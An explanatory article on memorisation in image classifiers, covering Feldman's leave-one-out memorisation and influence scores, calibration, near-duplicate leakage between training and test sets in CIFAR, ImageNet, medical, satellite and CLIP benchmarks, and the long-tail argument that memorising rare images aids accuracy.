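# Memorised near-duplicate images and overconfident predictions in image classifiers

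## What it means for a classifier to memorise an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "bobsled" or "canoe". Most are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels that people gave to many example pictures. The network can do this by learning what the bobsled pictures have in common, or by becoming dependent on one particular photograph and its label. Researchers call this dependence memorisation. The difference is easy to miss when a test picture is nearly the same as a training picture. The network then gives the right answer with high confidence, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise a bobsled.

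### Scores, confidence and calibration

The example pictures form the training set. Researchers keep a second labelled collection, the test set, out of training and count how many of its pictures the finished network classifies correctly. This count is meant to estimate generalisation, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes as the correct classification of new images. The standard theory assumes that training and test pictures are drawn independently from one source. A test picture that is another crop of a training picture breaks this assumption.

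Much of the research on memorisation uses three public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same resolution, but in a hundred classes, so each class has 500 training images. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes.

For every picture, a network computes one score per class. Suppose it gives a photograph 4 for bobsled, 2 for toboggan and 1 for canoe. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Here the powers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, their sum is 64.7, and the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts bobsled, and its confidence, the probability of the class it predicts,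 is 0.84. The margin is one class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, which for bobsled is 4 − 2 = 2. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) always computes the margin for the correct class, so a mistake gives a negative margin. If the photograph showed a toboggan, its margin would be 2 − 4 = −2.

A confidence of 0.84 can be taken at face value only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example, in which about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration describes groups of predictions, so nobody can check it on a single image. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the accuracy it would reach on new images of the same kind.

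In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the confidence of an older five-layer design was close to its accuracy. They suggested a plausible cause but did not claim to have proved it. Training lowers a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once the network gets almost every training picture right, it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident. Doubling the three scores above, to 8, 4 and 2, raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 and cuts the penalty from 0.17 to 0.02, but bobsled was already in first place, so the network is no better at telling sleds apart. A later study of newer networks, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), again traced much of the miscalibration to overconfidence or underconfidence.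 It also found that calibration got worse in every model as the test images became less like the training images.

### Random labels

A network can score perfectly on its training set without having learned its classes. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016, usually cited by its 2017 conference date) showed this with the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The researchers replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. The networks fitted the labels even though there was no pattern to learn, since a frog was as likely to be labelled "truck" as "frog".

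| Small Inception network on CIFAR-10, 2016 | Correct on training set | Correct on test set |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random labels | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, blind guessing gets 10%. So the two networks had identical training scores, although only one had learned anything useful about the ten classes. A network can fit a random label only by learning the individual picture that carries it. Zhang and colleagues also found that a network could fit 95.2% of more than a million random labels in ImageNet, and that networks could fit random labels even when they replaced the pictures with random pixels. Training took only modestly longer than with true labels.

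Networks trained with only some of the labels randomised fitted all of them, correct and random, and still did better than chance on the test set, though by less as the share of random labels grew. A network can therefore learn a class and memorise individual pictures at the same time, so we have to ask of each image whether the network has memorised it.

The result shows what networks are able to do, but not how much they memorise when the labels are correct. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question more directly. It trained a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on ImageNet's true labels, and also gave each training picture one of 100,000 arbitrary tags. A single extra layer was trained to predict the tag from the network's internal description of the picture, without affecting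 the main training. By the end it got about 70% of the tags right, while the same layer failed on an untrained network. Ordinary training on correct labels therefore leaves a good deal of information about individual pictures in the network, though this does not yet show that any prediction depends on it.

A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images, though nothing about the classes. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed that its weights align with the statistical structure of the images, which can speed up later training on a real task. Why networks that can memorise so much generalise at all is still an open question. Sterkenburg and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the popular explanation, a built-in preference for simple solutions, lacks the theorem needed to support it.

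### Leaving an image out

To say that a network memorised *this* picture, one needs a definition for single pictures. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what seems to be the first formal one. Train many networks on the whole training set and note how often they classify the picture correctly. Then take the picture out, train many more, and note how often those get it right. The memorisation score is the difference:

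$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ is the picture in question, $y_i$ is its label, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that picture. $A$ is the training procedure, and $h$ is a network it produces. We need the probabilities because the weights start from random values, and two runs on the same data give slightly different networks.

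Suppose, as an invented example, that a bobsled photograph shows the sled from directly above, half hidden in spray. Networks trained with the photograph classify it correctly 98% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time. Its memorisation score is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised if its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5. An ordinary side view of a bobsled might be classified correctly 99% of the time by networks trained with it and 97% by networks trained without it, a score of only 0.02, because networks can learn to recognise it from hundreds of other side views. Labelling errors are the extreme case of memorisation. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), which still uses Feldman's score, gives the example of a cat labelled "chair". A network would not learn to give that label from other images of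 cats and chairs, however many it saw.

The same subtraction works across two pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training picture $i$ on test picture $j$ as

$$\text{infl}(A,S,i,j) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

where $x'_j$ and $y'_j$ are the test picture and its label. Suppose the test set contains a photograph of the same sled, taken from above a moment later. Networks get it right 95% of the time if the first photograph was in training and 25% of the time if it was not, so the influence is 0.70. Now put the training picture itself in the place of the test picture. The second formula turns into the first. Memorisation is simply the influence of an image on itself, or "self-influence", as Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, put it. A memorised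 training image together with a test image of the same class that depends markedly on it makes a high-influence pair.

The score describes a training procedure, averaged over many runs, so it cannot be calculated from a single trained network. It concerns only the label, so a high score does not mean that the network stores the picture or could redraw it. Large networks classify nearly every training picture correctly, which keeps the first term close to 1. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) observe in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* that differences in the score between pictures therefore come mostly from the second term, the accuracy when the picture is left out of training. This term is called the consistency score, and for the overhead bobsled it is 0.20.

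Becker and colleagues point out that this formula can miss memorised near-copies. Suppose the training set held two almost identical shots of the overhead bobsled. If one were removed, the classifier could still learn the label from the other, so accuracy might fall only from 98% to 96%, and each shot would score 0.02. Both could be thoroughly memorised and still score no higher than the plainest side view. The influence formula has the same problem when a test picture has two near-copies in the training set.

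Feldman notes that the expected memorisation score, averaged over the training set, equals the expected gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new pictures. A procedure that reaches 100% on the training set and 76% on new pictures therefore has an average score of about 0.24. Finding out which pictures account for this average takes a lot of computation, because applying the definition literally to a set of 50,000 pictures would require millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training on random subsets.

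Other writers use the word differently. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that the field has no widely adopted definition and that many papers say "memorisation" when they mean fitting or even learning. Lukasik and colleagues list half a dozen meanings, including zero training error and reliance on spurious correlations. "Overfitting" is also a common synonym, but Usynin and colleagues reject it because overfitting is a failure on new data, where memorising some pictures can improve results. The leave-one-out sense suits this subject best because it ties a correct answer to a particular training image.

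### Copies, odd images and hard images

A near-duplicate shows the same shot or scene as another image and differs only in crop, colour, scale or a small shift of view. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) uses the term more narrowly, for two versions of a single camera shot, and classes different but barely distinguishable pictures as "very similar". Train-test leakage occurs when the training set contains copies or near-duplicates of test images.

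An atypical example is an image unlike most others of its class, such as the overhead bobsled, though it may still resemble a few of them. Feldman thinks of a class as a mixture of subpopulations, or groups of similar images. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, and each species appears close up, in foliage or against the sky. Some of these groups are common, but a great many are rare, and the rare ones make up the long tail. The groups depend on which images the network treats as similar, so they may not match any category a person would name.

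An atypical image may still be correctly labelled. Among the examples Feldman and Zhang published, those with memorisation scores near 1 were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. *APEX* (2026) likewise warns that rare but valid images and labelling errors both get high scores and should be distinguished.

A hard test image is one that networks usually get wrong, or disagree on, when they train without a close match to it. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) found that networks trained on different subsets of the data gave varying answers on some images and repeatedly chose the same wrong class on others. The definition excludes close matches because a near-duplicate in the training set makes a hard image look easy, and an ordinary test score does not show that this has happened.

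### Two senses of "brittle"

Researchers call a correct prediction brittle if a small change would make it wrong, but some mean a change to the training set and others mean a change to the image. For Ilyas and colleagues, a prediction is brittle if removing a few training images and retraining the network makes it misclassify the test image. The smallest set of training images whose removal has this effect is the test image's data support. Baldock and colleagues leave the network as it is and measure brittleness by the input margin, the smallest change to the image that changes the prediction. They distinguish this from the output margin, which is the gap between scores described earlier.

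A prediction can withstand changes to the image but depend on a single training picture, or the reverse. Training commonly includes randomly shifted and cropped versions of each picture, and Barz and Denzler note that a near-duplicate may in effect be one of those versions. The network's prediction for it might then stay the same after much further cropping but change if the original were removed from the training set. The prediction for a typical side view of a bobsled might not depend on any single training picture, yet a carefully chosen change to the image's pixels might switch the label to canoe.

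### One case and three views

The second overhead photograph, the one in the test set, is hard to classify. Networks trained without its near-copy get it right a quarter of the time. With the near-copy in training, the network predicts "bobsled" with confidence 0.97, and the test score rises by one correct answer. A calibration check on a batch of such images would also show no problem, because the network classifies nearly all of them correctly. But for a new photograph of a bobsled from an equally strange angle, with no near-copy in training, a confidence of 0.97 could be far too high.

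Barz and Denzler argue that correct answers based on memorised images inflate test scores. Feldman argues that a network has to memorise odd images to be accurate, because training has no way to distinguish in advance which of them represent rare groups that will appear again. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue that memorisation can take the place of learning, because a network that has fitted the common cases with a misleading shortcut and memorised the exceptions has no training errors left to push it towards the features that define the class.

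## The view that near-duplicates inflate test scores

Both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million small pictures that its makers gathered by typing some 75,000 nouns into image search engines. These searches often return the same photograph several times, in different crops and colours, so some copies end up in both the training and test sets when the images are divided. The makers of CIFAR-10 compared images pixel by pixel and removed the near-duplicates they found, but a small shift or change of colour alters nearly every pixel and leaves the scene the same. In 2019, Barz and Denzler set out to find the copies that this kind of comparison misses and to work out how much they had raised the scores of well-known networks.

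### The search for copies

Barz and Denzler first trained a small network on the training images of each collection. A network of this type reduces a picture to a list of numbers, called features, just before it computes its class scores. They took the features of every training and test image, scaled each list, as a vector, to the same length, and found the training image with the nearest features to each test image. The training had included randomly altered versions of every picture, so a picture and its shifted copy should have almost the same features.

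A simple distance cutoff would have caught most of the copies but also many unrelated pairs, so one annotator checked the pairs by eye, closest first. The annotator sorted them into exact duplicates (almost all pixels about the same), near-duplicates (two versions of one camera shot), "very similar" pairs (different pictures that are hard to tell apart) and "different" pairs. The annotator stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row, and so could have missed copies with unusual features.

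A test image is matched if its nearest training image fell into any of the first three categories. CIFAR-10 had 286 matched test images and CIFAR-100 had 891, most of them near-duplicates. Another 39 test images in CIFAR-10 and 104 in CIFAR-100 had a match elsewhere in the test set. The percentages in the paper's abstract, 3.3% and 10%, include both kinds, but later papers often repeat them as the share of test images with a copy in the training set. That share is 2.9% for CIFAR-10 and 8.9% for CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler suppose that CIFAR-100 has more matches because its classes are narrower, since it is probably easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 of maple trees.

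### What the copies add to a score

ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, made no mistakes on the matched CIFAR-10 images, compared with an error of 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, its error was 2.9% on the matched images and 26.1% on the full test set. Barz and Denzler took this as confirmation that networks can classify such images "far too easily by memorization".

We can calculate how much the near-duplicates lowered the measured error by removing them from the test set. An error of 26.1% on CIFAR-100 means about 2,605 mistakes in 10,000 images, of which only about 26 were on the 891 matched images. Without the matched images, there are 2,579 mistakes in 9,109 images, an error of about 28.3%. The near-duplicates therefore lowered the error by a little over two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation raises the error from 5.3% to 5.4%.

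Barz and Denzler replaced the copies with new pictures from Tiny Images, checking by hand that none of these were duplicates themselves. They called the resulting test sets ciFAIR and tested six networks on the old and new versions.

| Error in 2019 | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
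| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet-272 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

Error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The abstract describes this as a drop in accuracy of "between 9% and 14%" relative to the original performance, but those percentages are relative rises in error. PyramidNet's error on CIFAR-100, for example, rose by 2.33 points from 17.05%, a relative increase of 13.7%, while its accuracy fell only from about 83% to 81%.

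The ranking of the networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two networks, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places. Barz and Denzler concluded that researchers had not yet tuned their designs to the duplicates. They still worried that all six networks could profit from the copies, because each was large enough to memorise the whole training set. A smaller network that generalised just as well but could not memorise the copies would have looked worse than it was, and perhaps nobody would have published it. We can't tell from the table whether that happened.

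The increases in the table are also larger than those from removing the matched images, because the replacements were unusually hard. ResNet-110 made about 51 more mistakes on ciFAIR-10 than on CIFAR-10. Since it had made none on the 286 matched images, it must have misclassified at least 15% of their replacements, compared with 5.4% of the unmatched originals. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-100, at least 34% compared with 28%. The ciFAIR gap therefore overstates how much the copies helped, at least for this network and especially on CIFAR-10.

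### Why the effect on CIFAR-10 is small

A year earlier, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had found the same copies while studying a different question in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. They collected about 2,000 new test pictures from Tiny Images, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Common networks that scored 93% on the old test set scored about 85% on the new one. Leaked copies were an obvious possible cause of the drop, because the researchers had screened their own pictures for duplicates more strictly than the makers of CIFAR-10 had.

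They looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each old test image under two similarity measures, and counted a match whenever both pictures showed the same object in the same pose, ignoring small shifts and differences in zoom, colour or stretch. This criterion is looser than requiring both pictures to come from the same camera shot. It gave about 800 matched images, or 8% of the test set, well over twice Barz and Denzler's count. Most networks classified 99 to 100% of them correctly.

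Yet the copies could explain at most one point of the drop. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the sum for a network with 93% accuracy overall and 100% on the matched images. If $a$ is its accuracy on the rest, then

$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1.00,$$

which makes $a$ about 0.924. The copies had added 0.6 points, and the drop was between 8 and 9. The researchers put most of the rest down to the new pictures being slightly harder than the old ones, although they had tried to avoid this. The difficult ciFAIR replacements, which came from the same source, fit that explanation.

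The same sum works for any test set. If a share $p$ of the test images have matches, the gain from including them is

$$\text{gain} = p \times (\text{accuracy on matched images} - \text{accuracy on the rest}).$$

If a network already classifies 92% of the unmatched images correctly, even perfect memorisation of the copies can raise its test score only a little. Copies inflated the score more on CIFAR-100 because it has three times as many matched images and because ResNet-110 misclassified more than a quarter of the unmatched ones.

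Copies can also come from a second collection in transfer learning, where researchers train a network on a large set such as ImageNet and then on a smaller one. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, searched ImageNet's training set for images from twelve smaller collections. They found 137 of the CIFAR-10 test images and 229 of the CIFAR-100 test images. These are worst-case counts, because they set their detector to accept some false matches in order to miss very few real ones. Their best network scored 98.04% on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 98.02% without the matched images. On CIFAR-100, it scored 87.7% and 87.5%.

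### Were the matched images easy anyway?

These calculations all compare matched images with other images, but the two groups may differ in more ways than whether an image has a copy. A plain product shot of an orange may exist in a dozen versions on the web because it is so ordinary, and a network might recognise it without having seen any of them. In that case, the network's high accuracy on matched images would not be evidence of memorisation.

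The size of the effect depends on how well a network would have classified the matched images without training on their copies. Suppose ResNet-110 would still have got 90% of the 891 matched CIFAR-100 images right. The copies then raised its accuracy on those images from 90% to 97%, which adds about 0.6 points to its total score. If we instead assume that the matched images are no easier than the rest, the estimate is 2.3 points. Nobody can tell from the published error rates which figure is nearer the truth. Finding out would require training networks with and without the copies.

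Larger audits have since narrowed the gap in the argument, mostly by making fairer comparisons. One of the most careful is Larson and Leach's *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026). In most of the collections it covers, each image shows the bytes of a computer program as grey pixels, and the usual task is to name the malware family the program belongs to. Members of a family share code, so copies are common. In one collection, MaleVis, 50.6% of the test images had an exact or near-duplicate in the training set.

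Larson and Leach trained the same type of network on seven collections, once with the images split at random and once with only one image kept from each group of near-duplicates, so that no test image had a copy in training. They also compared matched and unmatched test images within the random split, after reweighting the unmatched ones to give both groups the same mix of families.

| ResNet-50, October 2026 | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, copies removed | Lead of matched over unmatched images, in points |
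|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | 63.4% | 52.9% | 32.9 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.7% | 70.3% | 20.8 |
| MaleVis | 96.4% | 90.3% | 20.4 |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.3% | 87.1% | 14.4 |
| AndroDex | 96.3% | 92.7% | 4.8 |
| Malimg | 99.6% | 99.1% | 5.6 (within the noise) |
| Dumpware10 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 2.8 (within the noise) |

Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points in five of the seven collections. Smaller training sets did not cause the drop, because adding further duplicates of the training images left accuracy almost unchanged. The reweighting also rules out the possibility that matched images came from easier families, but not that they were easier images within their families. A program that exists in fifty near-identical versions may be very typical of its family, and so easy to classify even without the other forty-nine.

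ImageNet allows a different check because many of its duplicate images have conflicting labels. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found that 789 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, were also in the training set. For 778 of these, the training copy had a different label. A ResNet-50 with an overall accuracy of 80.4% classified only 29% of the 778 correctly, but all 11 of the others. Among near-duplicate pairs that were not exact copies, it was right 96% of the time when the labels agreed and 31% when they differed.

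If copied images were merely easy, the label on the training copy shouldn't matter so much. This is fairly good evidence that the copies affect the network's answers, but some of the difference must come from ambiguity. A picture that ended up in two classes probably fits both, and even a network that had never seen the copy would have to guess which label the test set uses. Leakage also didn't inflate the score in this case, since removing the 789 identical images raised it from 80.4% to 81.2%.

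### Medical and satellite images

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) found heavy leakage but no inflation in a popular collection of brain scans for classifying tumours. Of its 1,600 test images, 460 (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. The team trained nine types of network and scored each on the test set with and without those images. The scores of the six best networks changed by at most 0.3 points, and the three weakest scored two or three points higher without the duplicates.

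The researchers suggest that the matched scans may have been harder than the others, that training may have been too short and too varied for much memorisation, or that the task may have been so easy that memorising brought no advantage. They found some support for the last explanation. A simple program that used only file properties, such as size and compression settings, classified scans as tumour or no tumour with 95.9% balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes), because the two kinds of scan came from different sources.

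They also tried to measure directly whether the matched scans were easy, using two networks that had not trained on any of these collections and so could not have memorised the copies. One did 3.5 points better on the matched scans than on the rest, and the other did 10.1 points worse. The researchers dropped the comparison and reported the failure. It is a useful warning that even the direction of the difference in difficulty can depend on which network is used to measure it.

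The scans without a near-duplicate were not independent of the training set either. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test images to a patient, and for 192 of them the training set contained another slice from the same patient. A search for duplicates misses two slices through the same tumour because they are different images, but they may help a network almost as much as duplicates do. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports higher accuracy when images are split without regard to patient than when each patient's images are kept together, in a collection with no exact duplicates. A follow-up experiment with a fixed test set did not establish the cause.

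Leakage varies widely between medical image collections. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) reports that 20 of 78 test images in a breast-ultrasound set nearly duplicate an image used for training or tuning, compared with one of 681 in a colonoscopy set. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the training and test sets of WSI-Bench, a collection of microscope slides, share 83.1% of their cases. Measured leakage also depends on the search method. When Vangala and colleagues ran a standard duplicate detector on a set of chest X-rays that had no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images because chest X-rays look so alike.

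A related problem arises in satellite images, where researchers often classify single pixels by crop or tree species, and pixels a few metres apart are nearly interchangeable. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks draw training and test pixels at random from one scene, and that networks score close to the maximum on them even with very few labelled examples. To keep neighbouring pixels from being split between training and test sets, *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping* (2025) divided its map into blocks 60 metres wide and assigned each block to only one side of the split. Though not strictly near-duplicates, neighbouring pixels break the assumption of independent test images in the same way.

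Near-duplicates sometimes make very little difference to test scores. In AQUA20, a collection of underwater photographs, 94 of 1,612 test images have a match in training, twice the share in CIFAR-10. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 91.1% in *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026). Copies would have been far more common in *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of discarded data-centre hardware, if its makers had split it at random: 75% of test images would have had one in training. They reduced this to zero by keeping each group of near-duplicates together.

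### Web-scale training sets

The largest training sets come from the web, where most of the well-known test sets are also available. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It can classify a picture without further training by checking which class name fits it best as a caption. CLIP did surprisingly well on test sets meant to be unlike ordinary photographs, such as sketches, and researchers began to ask whether this was because its training data had included the test images.

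A simple comparison suggests that near-duplicates raise test scores. Ramos and colleagues tested an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public set of about 400 million captioned images. It correctly classified 67.7% of the 2,281 ImageNet validation images that had a close match in LAION, and 53.5% of the rest. But the matched images may have been easier to begin with, and they made up only 4.6% of the total, so leaving them out lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points.

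Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, avoided this problem by changing the training set and keeping the test set fixed. They first confirmed the pattern on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, where accuracy rose from 35% on sketches with no similar image in LAION to as much as 69% on sketches with a duplicate there. Then they removed every training image that was closer to one of the sketches than any image in ImageNet's training set was, and retrained CLIP from scratch.

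Removing the similar images lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. In a similar experiment with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%, and on four further test sets the change was under 1% of the original score. So the similar images did help, and this time the effect can't be explained just by easy test images. But they account for a small part of CLIP's success. The researchers estimate that a network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would have scored about 14% on the sketches. Near-duplicates probably caused only part of the 5.4-point loss, because most of the 8.3 million training images removed were similar pictures, not copies, and only 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION.

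## The view that memorising rare images is necessary for accuracy

Near-duplicates account for only a small part of what networks memorise. Most training images have no copy in the test set, yet networks fit nearly all of them, including odd photographs and labelling errors. In 2019 Feldman pointed out that networks often got 95 to 100% of their training images right but only 50 to 80% of test images. Standard theory could not explain this well, because fitting an outlier or a wrong label makes a model more complicated without improving it on new images, so a well-tuned training procedure should not fit such cases. Feldman argued that a procedure that didn't fit them would also fail to fit rare but genuine images, because it cannot distinguish the two.

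### Images seen only once

The argument treats each class as a mixture of groups whose frequencies have a long tail. The standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. A training set drawn from such a mixture has many images from the common groups, just one image, called a singleton, from each of many rare groups, and none from many others.

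Suppose the overhead bobsled is a singleton in a training set of *n* images. If overhead bobsled shots make up roughly one in every *n* images in the world, more of them will turn up, and a network that has memorised the first may classify the others correctly. But the photograph may also be an outlier of a kind that will practically never appear again, in which case memorising it has no benefit and does little harm. A training procedure can't distinguish these cases from a single image.

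The same reasoning applies to some labelling errors. If someone has labelled an ordinary side view of a bobsled "canoe", hundreds of other side views show that the label is wrong, and memorising it is unnecessary and possibly harmful. A singleton has no similar images to compare it with, so its own label is the best evidence of its class. The best policy is therefore to fit that label whenever it is more likely to be right than any other, even though some labels fitted this way will be wrong.

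### The cost of not fitting them

To put a number on this, Feldman strips the problem down until nothing is left of an image except the group it belongs to. Every group has one correct label. Chance assigns each group a frequency from a known list, so the training procedure may know how long the tail is but not which groups are in it. The theorem compares a procedure's expected error with the lowest error that any procedure could reach from the same training set:

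$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} \;+\; \sum_{\ell \ge 1} \tau_\ell \cdot (\text{groups with } \ell \text{ training images that the model gets wrong})$$

Here $\tau_\ell$ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it supplied $\ell$ of the $n$ training images. Each group that the model gets wrong therefore adds its expected share of future images to the error. For singletons, the formula is

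$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a group. The chance that a group supplies exactly one training image is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is an average frequency that gives most weight to the groups most likely to produce singletons.

Suppose, for example, that a training set has 1,000 images. Half of all images come from 500 groups that each make up one image in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 groups that each make up one in a million. Each of the 500 more common groups has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, which gives about 184 singletons. The very rare groups add about 500 more, since they almost never appear twice. About 27% of these 684 singletons come from the more common groups, so $\tau_1$ is about 0.27 × 0.001, or 0.00027.

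A model that gets all 684 singletons wrong adds 684 × 0.00027 to its error, or about 18 percentage points. If there are only two classes, a model that guesses gets half of them right and loses about 9 points. A model could ignore a particular 500 of the singletons, nearly three quarters, and lose at most 0.05 points, but nothing in the training set shows which 500 they are.

The result depends on some groups having a frequency near 1/*n*. If the 500 more common groups were replaced with 50 that each make up one image in a hundred, each would supply about ten training images and almost never just one. Practically every singleton would then be an outlier, and not fitting them would barely reduce accuracy. Feldman also proves that without groups whose frequency is near 1/*n*, ignoring singletons has a negligible effect on accuracy, however many there are.

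For a more realistic tail, Feldman uses a Zipf distribution with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training images. About 17% of the images are then singletons, and each one that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/*n* to its error. Getting them all wrong would add about 8 percentage points. Guessing among ten equally common classes would get a tenth of them right, reducing the added error to about 7 points, the figure Feldman gives. Even the best procedure has an error of about 15% in this setting.

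Ignoring a singleton reduces accuracy less when its label is doubtful. In a second theorem, the loss of accuracy is multiplied by the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If these are 90% and 5%, the loss is 0.85 times what it would be if the label were certain, so fitting the singleton is still better.

### From groups to photographs

The theorem is about fitting images, and applying it to memorising photographs requires two further assumptions. One is that the network cannot predict a singleton's label from the other images. If a network could learn to recognise a sled from above by training on ordinary side views, it would fit the overhead photograph without memorising it. The amount of memorisation needed therefore depends on what else the network has learned.

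The other assumption is that fitting one image changes the network's predictions for others in its group, which isn't guaranteed. A camera practically never takes exactly the same picture twice, so classifying a training image correctly doesn't in itself improve accuracy on new images. One could give any network a list of its training images and have it misclassify exactly those, and its test accuracy would stay the same. Feldman calls the link between fitting an image and predictions for the rest of its group "coupling", and shows that failing to fit an image reduces accuracy less when coupling is weak. Coupling holds for nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training image, if the groups are well separated, and Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers. For deep networks, the only argument is by analogy, since their last layers behave somewhat like both.

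The experimental evidence in 2019 was indirect. Feldman cited tests of differential privacy, a training method that strictly limits how much any single example can change the model and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. In 2017 Papernot and colleagues reported that private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house numbers. The theory predicts drops like these, but private training also adds random noise, which could lower accuracy by itself.

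Another experiment from 2017 seemed to count against the theory. Arpit and colleagues used regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage complicated fits, to make networks worse at fitting random labels. Accuracy on the true labels hardly fell, and they took this to mean that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman replied that nearly all of these networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, with test accuracy of at most 78%, so they must still have been memorising many labels. Regularisation had reduced their capacity to memorise a wholly random dataset, but a real dataset requires much less memorisation.

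### A few thousand networks in place of millions

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory directly in 2020. If the theory is right, many memorised training images should each make a network more accurate on a particular test image. Finding these images by leaving out one at a time would require training about 100 networks per image to keep the random error of each estimate near 0.1, or five million networks for a training set of 50,000 images.

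Their estimator gets all the scores from one batch of networks:

1. Draw a few thousand random subsets of the training set, each containing 70% of the images.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each training image, find the share of networks that classify it correctly among those whose subset contained it, and the same share among those whose subset did not. The first share minus the second is the estimated memorisation score.
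4. For each training image and each test image, split the networks in the same way, but count correct answers on the test image. The difference is the estimated influence.

Using the same 2,000 networks for every image avoids having to train new ones for each comparison. About 1,400 of them trained on the overhead bobsled image and about 600 did not, and the split is different for each image. The two groups in a comparison also differ in which other images they trained on, but those differences are random and tend to average out.

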